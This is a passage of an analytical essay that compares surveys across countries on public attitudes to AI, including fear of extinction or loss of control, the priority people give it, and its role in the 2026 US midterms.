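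In the other surveys, Americans were also the most pessimistic or close to it. Cave reports that Gallup ranked the United States as the most concerned of its 37 countries, and that negative emotions outweighed positive ones only there, in Egypt and in the Palestinian territories. He says that 36 percent of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, but Crónica gives 36 percent as the share who expected it to harm the country, so one of them must have misread the release. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were the most likely in the Ipsos survey to say that AI would make their country's economy worse.

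Ipsos adds that this pessimism "isn't uniquely American" and puts the United States alongside Canada, Australia and Great Britain. Pew's figures for Greece, Italy and Poland do not fit the argument in Social Europe that hostility to AI is Anglo-American, though Ipsos' grouping would. Ipsos' results for France and the Netherlands do not fit it either, because the share of people there who see more benefits than drawbacks is about as low as in the United States.

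Gallup's researchers prefer the term "worried West". Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but added that he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. The seven rich Western countries in Gallup's early data are the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, New Zealand, Malta and the Netherlands. English is the main language in five of them and an official one in Malta, so they are a poor sample of the West. Pew found high concern in Brazil and Gallup did not, which is another reason to wait for the full results from 140 countries.

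South Korea illustrates why a single survey question is a poor guide to a country's attitude to AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 18 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI and 21 percent were mainly excited, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that 76 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, the same as in Australia and more than the 71 percent in the United States. South Koreans were also among the most likely to say that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. When asked how they felt about AI, 61 percent chose the middle answer, between mainly concerned and mainly excited. If that answer counts as concern, 79 percent of South Koreans were concerned, compared with 89 percent of Americans, and the gap between the two countries shrinks from 34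 points to 10.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023. It was 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. Roser points out that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. That probably made AI sound less threatening, so some of the rise since 2021 may come from the wording.

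The jump came in the months when ChatGPT spread and the open letter and the extinction statement appeared, so Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. The national figure hardly moved over the next three years, despite more warnings and new products. But between 2024 and 2026 the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were mainly concerned rose from 40 to 55 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), while it held steady or fell among older groups.

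Between 2025 and 2026, concern about AI held steady in the United States but rose by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia. Among Swedes under 35, it nearly doubled, from 24 to 45 percent. This could have happened because an American mood spread through the internet, or because Swedes got to know the same products a little later than Americans did. The interviews ended in May 2026, before the warnings of that September.

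### National income

Pew found that people in rich countries expect more economic damage from AI. The median share expecting fewer jobs was 55 percent in 18 high-income countries and 36 percent in 18 middle-income ones. Southern reports that the correlation between a country's GDP per capita and the share expecting job losses was 0.60, and that the correlation with having heard or read a lot about AI was 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean that the countries lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 that they show no such tendency. Squaring the number gives the share of the differences between countries that the line accounts for:

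expected job loss: 0.60² = 0.36

awareness: 0.74² = 0.55

So income accounts, in this statistical sense, for about a third of the differences in expected job losses and somewhat more than half of the differences in awareness. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) found that the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI ranged from 4 percent in Bangladesh, where GDP per capita is about 2,600 dollars, to 53 percent in Singapore, where it is close to 100,000 dollars.

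Some of the link with jobs could arise because people in poorer countries more often have no opinion. A median of 34 percent in middle-income countries were not sure what AI would do to jobs, compared with 22 percent in high-income countries. Among those with an opinion, roughly 71 percent in high-income countries and 55 percent in middle-income countries expect fewer jobs. Leaving out people who were unsure narrows the gap only from 19 points to about 16, so most of it reflects a real difference in opinion.

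Pew Research Center says that concern and excitement about AI are "much less closely related" to GDP per capita than expectations about jobs or inequality are. The median share mainly concerned was 40 percent in high-income countries and 31 percent in middle-income ones. The medians for excitement were almost the same, at 14 percent and 13 percent. People in Israel and South Korea, both rich countries, are fairly relaxed about AI, while concern is high in Brazil, a middle-income country.

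### Trust and the public mood

The survey in Pew Research Center (2025) only partly fits Lewis's explanation that people fear AI because they have lost faith in institutions. It found that 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not, while only 22 percent of Greeks trusted theirs. Greece's low trust and high concern fit the explanation, but Americans were at least as concerned about AI as Greeks despite being twice as likely to trust their country to regulate it.

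Within countries the pattern is more regular, and people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their country more to regulate it. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to do so in 2025, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. Roser reports that 49 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2026, a gap of 7 points compared with 18 points for trust. Even this modest link may exist because concern causes distrust, since people who are already uneasy about AI may doubt that any government can manage it. Republicans were also judging a government led by their own party.

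Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault, more broadly, that people who already feel worried or stressed may carry that mood into their answers about AI. This could help explain why Americans gave answers similar to those of Egyptians and Palestinians. He added that Gallup's data can't separate people's feelings about AI from the circumstances they live in. Gault also notes that Israel has used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, which gives Palestinians a more specific reason to worry about it.

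What governments tell their citizens may also affect attitudes to AI. A researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She cautioned that this does not mean they are unconcerned about catastrophic risks. No one has tested whether such messages explain the high optimism in China and Vietnam, where more than 90 percent of respondents told Gallup that AI would mostly make daily life better.

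### Frey's argument about expertise

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, offers his own explanation of the Ipsos survey results in The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance*. In China, 85 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, as did 80 percent in India and 77 percent in Indonesia, but only 38 percent in the United States. Frey rejects fear of catastrophe as the reason for the gap, partly because AI researchers educated in Asia rated that risk higher than those educated in the West.

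Frey then considers whether wealth explains these attitudes. Richer Americans are more optimistic about AI, which contradicts the theory that rich people are warier because they have more to lose from disruption. When Quinnipiac asked in 2025 whether AI would bring more good or more harm to people's daily lives, 60 percent of respondents with household incomes above $200,000 said good, but only 26 percent of those with incomes below $50,000 did. Recent growth explains attitudes slightly better. Frey cites research by Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues showing that people who grew up during fast growth are less likely to think that one group's gain must be another's loss. But he also finds less enthusiasm for AI in fast-growing Poland and Ireland than in Spain and Italy, and high enthusiasm in Argentina and South Africa, whose economies have stagnated for a generation.

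Frey's own answer is that AI competes with experts in rich countries, but in poorer ones it provides expertise that people otherwise lack. A patient in Lyon compares an AI assistant with the doctor she could have seen, while a patient in the Sahel may compare it with a distant clinic or no care at all. A rice farmer in the Indian state of Bihar who has never met an agronomist can use AI to get advice on weather, soil and crop disease. AI may also move professional work to countries with lower wages, because it narrows the gap between novices and experts. By Frey's figures, an accountant at one of the four biggest firms earns $76,000 in New York and $3,000 in Cairo. The law firm Clifford Chance has cut a tenth of its business services staff in London, citing AI, and moved work to India.

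This plausibly explains why people in rich countries expect job losses, and Pew's correlation of 0.60 is consistent with it. It explains feelings about AI less well. Singapore has plenty of doctors and accountants, yet Crónica reports that 83 percent of Gallup's respondents there expected AI to improve their daily lives and 77 percent expected it to help the country. South Koreans foresee the job losses Frey describes, but that mostly doesn't determine how they feel about AI. And if a lack of experts made people welcome AI, people in the poorest countries should be among the keenest, but Afghanistan, Malawi and Bangladesh were among the least optimistic countries in Gallup's survey. Frey could reply that people there have hardly had the chance to see what AI can supply, since only 3 percent of Malawians, for example, had ever used it.

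The Quinnipiac result that Frey uses against the income explanation also fits poorly with his own. Households earning more than $200,000 are the most hopeful, and they are where one would expect to find the lawyers and accountants whose expertise AI makes less scarce. Frey says the real losers are young Western graduates. In Canada, France and Sweden, Pew did find that young adults were more likely than older ones to expect job losses, but it found the same in India, Indonesia and Malaysia, where his argument suggests young people would gain.

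### Samples, habits of answering and missing countries

The Ipsos figures for China, India and Indonesia need the most caution. Online samples in such countries over-represent educated people in cities, who are more likely than the rest of the population to have used AI and to profit from it. Pew's face-to-face interviews in India are therefore a better guide to the views of all Indians than Ipsos' figure of 80 percent. Roser excluded volunteer panels from his American comparison. As an example of what can go wrong with them, he cites a poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a random sample, 3 percent agreed.

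Random samples have problems too. Pew Research Center reports that its American panel has a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, counting people who refused to join and those who later dropped out. Weighting can only partly make up for this nonresponse, just as it can only partly correct the problems with volunteer panels.

Survey methods also varied between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, Australian respondents and most American respondents answered online, while people in the other 23 countries spoke to an interviewer. People often give more positive answers to an interviewer than they do online, and the United States and Australia were both among the most concerned countries. The survey method can't be the main reason for the high level of concern in the United States, because Italians answered by phone and matched the American figure, but it could account for a few percentage points.

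Survey answering habits also differ between countries. People in some places agree more readily with survey statements, which would raise the Ipsos scores there, and people in East Asia tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do. South Korea's 61 percent in the middle may reflect that habit as much as real ambivalence. Translators also have to find a word as strong as "concerned" in every language, and even in English, "worried" and "concerned" appear to have produced very different totals. Comparing one country's results over time avoids much of this problem because its answering habits and translations stay roughly the same. Sweden's 9-point rise is therefore better evidence than its ranking against South Korea.

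Another difficulty is that Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI how they felt about it. Gault gives median awareness as 81 percent, but Crónica reports only 57 percent in Ecuador and 12 percent in Malawi. With roughly 1,000 interviews per country, only about 120 people in Malawi would have been asked about their feelings.

China is missing from Pew's surveys. Adding it would barely change a median that counts each country once, but China has about a sixth of the world's people and was among the most enthusiastic countries in both the Gallup and the Ipsos surveys. Some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and neither survey can show how many. The answers also concern daily life, benefits and drawbacks, so a respondent who expects AI to improve life next year could still fear that it will one day escape human control.

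## Fear of extinction or loss of control outside the United States

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, asking about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The countries were the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. In the United States, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Loupia's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026) gives the French figure as 62.3 percent and adds that only the Germans and the Spanish were clearly less likely to agree. The Ukrainian-language Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the range across the six countries as 55 to 65 percent. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts Britain and Canada, like France and the United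 States, at nearly two-thirds.

| Country | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Would rather pause AI development than continue it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nearly two-thirds | 51% |
| Canada | Nearly two-thirds | Between 45% and 51% |
| United States | 63% | 48% |
| France | 62% | Between 45% and 51% |
| Germany | More than half, but clearly fewer than in France | 45% |
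| Spain | More than half, but clearly fewer than in France | Between 45% and 51% |

The highest of the six figures must be Britain's or Canada's, because the American and French figures are both below 65 percent and the German and Spanish ones are lower still. Its lead of about 2 points means little, given a margin of error of 2.2 points in each country, but there is no sign that the fear was most common in the United States. The lowest figure is only about 8 points below the American one. If the fear were mainly American, that gap should have been far larger.

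The translation of "moderate" could account for a few points, because about a quarter of respondents chose that answer, but it can't explain why Britain and the United States had such similar results.

The poll is good evidence that people in other Western countries share the fear, but it can't show where they got it. Digi24 describes the results as the spread of a panic that began in Silicon Valley. A single poll can't show that, because it has no earlier reading to compare with. The fear could still have spread from the United States, since an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning and European newspapers had covered it. Europeans who got the fear from American news that week would have given the same answers as if they had held it for years.

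### The most extreme answer

Americans did stand out in one respect. Seventeen percent of them said that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, while Irtafax gives the average for the six countries as 12 percent. If each country counts equally, the average for the other five is:

(6 × 12 − 17) / 5 = 11 percent

Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 6-point gap between one sample of 2,000 people and five others combined. One of the five countries may still have come close to the American figure, since the comparison uses their average. The answer "moderate" was about equally common in the United States (26 percent) and the five other countries (25.8 percent on average).

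Twenty percent of Americans chose the answer in between, "significant". The totals for the six countries probably average about 61 percent, so roughly 23 percent of all respondents must have chosen "significant". Adding "significant" and "almost certain" then gives about 35 percent for the other five countries and 37 percent for the United States. Americans are hardly more likely to see a serious risk, but those who do are more inclined to call it almost certain. Perhaps more Americans have given up hope, or perhaps Americans are more willing to pick the end of a scale. The 17 percent is better evidence of an American hysteria than the 63 percent.

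Politico observed, according to Irtafax, that wariness about rapid AI development crosses party lines in Europe and Canada, while partisan differences are easier to see in the United States. Blaze Media reports that 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters wanted a pause. Nearly half of Trump voters also said that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead means taking risks. In several of the six countries, by contrast, a majority said they could accept falling behind if it meant a safer approach. Falling behind is easier to accept in a country that isn't leading, so this difference may have little to do with how dangerous people think AI is.

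### Germany

Germany was among the less worried of the six countries, but other polls there also found widespread fear. The research arm of Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, telephoned 1,006 people aged 16 and over in the second week of October 2026, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Umfrage: Große Mehrheit will Not-Aus-Schalter für KI-Systeme* (2026). Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 49 percent feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. This question is closer to loss of control than Politico's, which allowed for AI destroying humanity in any way.

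Bitkom's result falls within the range of American polls, a little above the 45 percent of Americans who told YouGov in spring 2026 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The polls' wording differs too much to say which country is more afraid. Bitkom's members sell AI and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's fear of it. Bitkom also polled by phone, so the result doesn't depend on who volunteers for internet surveys.

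In Germany, older people are more likely than younger people to fear extinction, the reverse of the American pattern. etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 61 percent of Germans aged 65 and over feared extinction, compared with 34 percent of those aged 16 to 29. In YouGov's American poll of 2023, the under-30s were twice as likely as the over-65s to be concerned. Older Germans also have the least experience of AI. In a survey by the Allensbach Institute in June 2026, 52 percent of people over 60 never used AI programs, compared with 6 percent of those aged 16 to 29, according to *Umfrage: Deutsche sehen KI überwiegend positiv*. It is therefore hard to blame the German fear on forums popular with young technology enthusiasts, though older people may have met the same arguments on television or in a newspaper. The German pattern also fits the idea that people fear what they don't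 know, an idea the American figures contradicted.

Allensbach interviewed 1,047 people three months before the September warnings, and 55 percent already feared a loss of control through AI, so some unease predated the warnings. But "loss of control" is vague in German too, and some respondents may have been thinking of their personal data or their jobs rather than of machines that no one can switch off.

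Other answers in the Bitkom poll are poor measures of fear. Ninety-two percent of respondents wanted every AI system to have an emergency off switch, including more than 90 percent of the youngest group, most of whom did not fear extinction. An off switch sounds like an easy precaution, and people can want one even if they think the danger is small. Eighty percent thought that AI in the wrong hands was a danger to humanity. Germans, like the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll, seem more worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own.

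Support for a pause in development is an even less reliable gauge, because it depends so much on how the question is worded. YouGov asked 2,161 German voters from 11 to 14 September whether they would support a temporary halt to the most powerful systems if experts had serious doubts that the risks could be controlled. Sonntagsblatt's *Umfrage: Große Mehrheit der Deutschen für KI-Entwicklungspause* (2026) reports that 64 percent said yes and 20 percent no. In Public First's poll, which overlapped with YouGov's by two days, only 45 percent of Germans wanted a pause. Public First asked them to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for significant benefits, while YouGov mentioned experts' doubts and no benefits. This probably explains most of the 19-point difference.

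YouGov's German results do support Politico's remark about party lines. Support for a halt ranged from 72 percent among Green voters to 61 percent among voters for the far-right AfD, and was 63 percent among those for the centre-right CDU/CSU. That 11-point range compares with a 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters on Public First's question.

### Britain, Spain and the English-speaking countries

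The most worried countries in Politico's poll include all three where English is the main language, which might suggest that the fear is common to English-speaking countries rather than specific to the United States. Attitudes to AI in general divide roughly that way. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and found the English-speaking countries consistently more negative. Social Europe reports that in a different nine-country survey, 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35 percent of people in continental Europe.

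France doesn't fit the pattern, because it belongs to the less negative group in YouGov's comparison but its result on extinction was within a point of the American one. People may judge the present harms of AI by what they see around them, such as lost jobs or fake images, and its future dangers by what scientists and executives tell them. People in France can hear those warnings as easily as people in Britain. Social Europe also reports that between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. People can evidently have no firm opinion of AI today and still think that it might one day be catastrophic.

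In Britain, worry about AI was already growing when Public First did its survey. YouGov titled its British findings from the time of the September warnings *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The impact of AI covers much more than extinction, so this trend is better evidence of general worry than of fear of catastrophe. If the worry had been building for longer, the British result is also harder to explain as a reaction to a single week's news.

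Spain's lower figure has a parallel in a 2026 survey of future risks by the AXA Foundation and Ipsos. According to El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático encabezan las amenazas globales* (2026), the foundation's director said that risks from AI and big data ranked first worldwide but only eighth among the Spanish public. Yet 75 percent of Spaniards felt vulnerable to those risks, compared with 67 percent of people worldwide. Spaniards may simply be more worried about other things. Their main concerns about AI were ethical issues such as bias and data protection, which have little to do with extinction.

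### Russia

A poll from Russia extends the comparison beyond the West. Russian Field, a polling firm, and the popular science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that the further development of AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) gives these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Definitely justified | 18% |
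| Rather justified | 41% |
| Rather exaggerated | 24% |
| Definitely exaggerated | 7% |
| Hard to say | 10% |

The newspaper says "more than 60 percent" called the fears justified, but its figures, 18 and 41 percent, add up to 59. Rounding can't explain the difference, since any two numbers that round to these add up to less than 60. The mistake is small, and either way a clear majority called the fears justified.

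The question is better balanced than most American ones because it presents the sceptical answer on equal terms, which leaves less room for respondents to agree by default. But someone might call the fear justified because they accept that experts have reason to worry, without being afraid themselves. The question also does not mention extinction.

For these reasons, the poll can't show whether Russians are more or less worried than Americans. The closest American equivalent may be CBS's finding that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and the Russian poll also found a majority. The 2.31-point margin of error that Komsomolskaya Pravda gives has the same limits as Politico's.

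Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, as in Germany. Forty-nine percent of those aged 18 to 29 called the fears justified, compared with 55 percent of those aged 30 to 44, 62 percent of those aged 45 to 59 and 68 percent of those over 60. The survey was online, so it can't show what Russians who stay offline think. But if time spent online were the main cause of the fear, the youngest group would probably be the most afraid, and it was the least afraid.

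### China

Pollsters have asked the Chinese public about AI in daily life and found high enthusiasm. Two academic studies from the past year are more relevant to loss of control, though neither was designed to measure fear of extinction.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 9,000 people about military AI in January 2026, in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Respondents rated their support for six uses of military AI, three involving lethal force and three not. In each set, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another, and acted alone in the third.

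Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries, including China. Chinese respondents therefore share at least one intuition with people who fear loss of control, which is that a machine should not kill without a human decision. However, this is only a ranking of the six uses within each country, so one public could be far more willing than another to accept autonomous killing even if both put it last. An army could also deploy such a weapon and keep the power to recall it, which would not be loss of control.

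The study also gives a reason to be careful about reading answers about risk as fear. Jungherr and his colleagues expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but across the nine countries those people were more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. People who believe AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it first, rather than want the technology stopped.

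*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey on what people want governments to do, covering 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. When asked directly, respondents in all seven countries strongly agreed that AI requires regulation, and support was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

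The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals with varying features. One proposal might put safety first, give control to government and rely on international agreement, while the other might put innovation first, leave control to companies and apply only nationally. Comparing how often people chose proposals with each feature shows how much that feature mattered. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This effect was about four times that of who regulates or whether regulation is national or international.

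The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they had no preference, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. Chinese respondents may well have a weak preference for safety, but the study can't confirm it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth driven by technology.

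Chinese respondents can therefore want AI regulated as strongly as Americans do and still be less willing to give up innovation for safety. This is some indirect evidence that they worry less about the dangers. It is indirect because the proposals dealt with AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and a person might want fast innovation in all three while fearing a superintelligent machine.

Official policy is a poor guide to public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg describe China's approach as rapid innovation with risks managed by the state. Chinese respondents agreed with part of this approach, since they preferred regulation by government to regulation by companies, and national rules to international ones. The United States government favours innovation and leaves much to the market, but American respondents preferred safety and government control. Inferring public opinion from policy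 would therefore be wrong for the United States, and could be wrong for China. Any reluctance to criticise the government probably matters less here than in other surveys of China, because the proposals were invented.

### Asia, Latin America and Africa

In September, Public First asked its extinction question only in Western countries. Earlier in 2026 the firm had polled 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, but the result GZERO Media (2026) reports is how many people ranked AI development among their top concerns, not how many think it could kill everyone. The large surveys by Pew, Gallup and Ipsos cover South Korea and much of Africa and Latin America, but their questions are also about AI in general. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety in Brazil, India and South Africa suggests that people there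 see dangers in AI, but it doesn't show which ones.

The best polling therefore counts against the claim that the fear is American. People in Britain, Canada and France are as fearful as Americans, people in Germany and Spain come fairly close, and most Russians think worry about losing control of AI is justified. There is still no such comparison for most of the world's population. The much warmer attitudes to AI in India and Indonesia are a reason to suspect that fear of extinction is lower there, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

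### Hope and fear in the same people

In Bitkom's survey of Germans, 49 percent feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and 56 percent saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity. At least 5 percent must therefore have given both answers, and the overlap could be far larger. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27 percent would have given both (0.49 × 0.56). The real figure is probably somewhat lower, since people who fear extinction are presumably less likely to see AI as an opportunity.

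Among people aged 65 and over, 61 percent feared extinction and 49 percent saw more opportunity than risk, so at least 10 percent held both views. Among those aged 16 to 29, the shares were 34 and 66 percent, so there may have been no one who held both.

The minimum overlap is larger in Allensbach's German survey, where 77 percent of respondents associated AI with progress and 55 percent feared a loss of control, so at least 32 percent did both. The vagueness of "loss of control" matters again here, because people can more easily associate AI with progress while worrying about their data than while fearing human extinction.

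A person can rationally expect AI to be beneficial and still think it could cause a catastrophe, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well and know that it might kill her. Someone who thinks AI will probably cure diseases but has a one in ten chance of destroying humanity might call it more of an opportunity than a risk, though others would say that such a chance of extinction outweighs any cure. Some of the many Indians who say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks may have considered the possibility of catastrophe and accepted it, while others may never have thought about it.

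## How much priority people give the worry

Salience is how much importance people give an issue compared with others. It can be low even when most people say they are concerned, because a pollster who asks about AI and extinction may be raising a subject they hadn't thought about all month. Saying "somewhat concerned" takes no effort, and people usually give a distant danger less priority than an immediate problem such as a rent increase. Hysteria implies distress and an urge to act, so it requires high salience, which the percentages in extinction polls don't measure.

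In April 2023, just after YouGov had found 46 percent of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults online how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. It pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people thought extinction probable, thought it would be terrible if it happened, or actually felt anxious about it. After adjusting the results to match the population, it found that 72 percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so daily worry about extinction was presumably rarer still. But the poll didn't ask about other worries for comparison, and people may not think much about nuclear war from day to day either.

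They also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42 percent picked nuclear war, 8 percent a pandemic and 4 percent AI, which came last of the five named causes, behind asteroids. This question doesn't count people who take AI seriously but fear something else more. In the same poll, 22 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, so at least 18 percent of adults held that view but picked another cause.

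### Fears of AI in 2026

AI has since moved up people's lists of concerns. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. GZERO Media reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This is the best sign so far that people worry about loss of control even when a pollster doesn't mention it. But "many" is imprecise, and job losses and misuse by bad actors were also among the most common fears, so someone who ranked AI highly might have been thinking only of their job.

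Chapman University in California has run a survey of American fears since 2014. For the 2026 edition, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. These are some of the fears in the top ten:

| Fear | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
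| The United States entering another world war | 58% |
| AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | 49.7% |

Tangermann (2026) concluded in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* that people fear AI more than a loved one's terminal diagnosis. But the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, and the fear of AI hurting the economy ranks below both fears about loved ones. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives the margin of error as 3.79 points, which is too large to establish the order from third to tenth place. The percentages measure how many people are afraid of something, not how often they think about it.

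It is also unclear whether the fear is new. Popular Science says that Chapman first asked about AI in 2026, but Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) already listed AI replacing people in the workforce, at 49.2 percent. The two AI fears in the 2026 top ten may be there because Chapman added questions about them.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes five AI fears, which concern politics, the economy, the environment, work and personal relationships. None is about extinction or loss of control. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that fewer people worried about threats to human civilisation than about misinformation, job losses or data privacy. So AI has become a prominent worry in the United States, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophe.

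### What people name without a prompt

Open-ended questions are a tougher test because people have to think of AI themselves. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, which regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, has no separate category for AI. Its category for advances in computers and technology has drawn 1 percent or less every month since April 2026. In December 2025, the Associated Press and NORC asked people to name up to five issues for the government to work on, which leaves room for lesser worries. AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025) reports that about four in ten named health care and about a third named the cost of living. Immigration was also prominent.

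The pattern is similar abroad, although the data are older. Gallup asked its question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the leading answers were the economy, work, governance and safety.

These questions can miss worry about future dangers, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone in 2045 can still sincerely call inflation the country's biggest problem now. Even so, it is hard to call a country hysterical about a subject that at most one person in a hundred mentions.

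*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post arguing that the belief hardly affects behaviour, cites a March 2026 Gallup survey about 16 national worries that did not include AI. Gallup chose the list, so the survey cannot show whether people would have named AI in answer to an open question.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

A month before the November 2026 midterm elections, 44 percent of registered voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), just behind abortion and gun policy and ahead of the environment. Fifty-four percent of voters backing Democrats called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of those backing Republicans. According to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress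 to focus on costs and Iran*, about four in ten voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress, half as many as wanted action on the cost of living.

Pew didn't ask these voters which AI issue mattered to them. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that in a survey from 28 September to 4 October, half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many (48 percent) were very concerned about people being unable to find work, and far more (74 percent) about petrol and energy prices.

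On election day, the AI issue that visibly moved voters was data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures to restrict them, in ten states. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, though another tracker listed 33 wins with some results still pending. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Free Press Journal says the same question was about "AI and data centers". If so, it is harder to tell which of the two those voters had in mind.

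Whether data centres changed who won is less certain. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25, and the link held after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres. An investment analyst quoted by Free Press Journal thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. CBS News (2026) called them clearly a referendum on Trump and attributed the Democrats' win to the economy, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran, without mentioning AI.

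There is little sign that fear of catastrophe drove the vote against data centres. The researchers writing in The Conversation asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment. Some people in that group may fear extinction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also attributes the opposition to electricity rates, water use and jobs. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for fears about jobs, livelihoods and energy prices.

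### Belief and behaviour

In Politico's poll of September 2026, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted to continue it. Since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, at least 15 percent saw that risk but didn't choose a pause. Support for a pause may not have grown since April 2023, when Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against, although its question described a pause on only some kinds of AI research.

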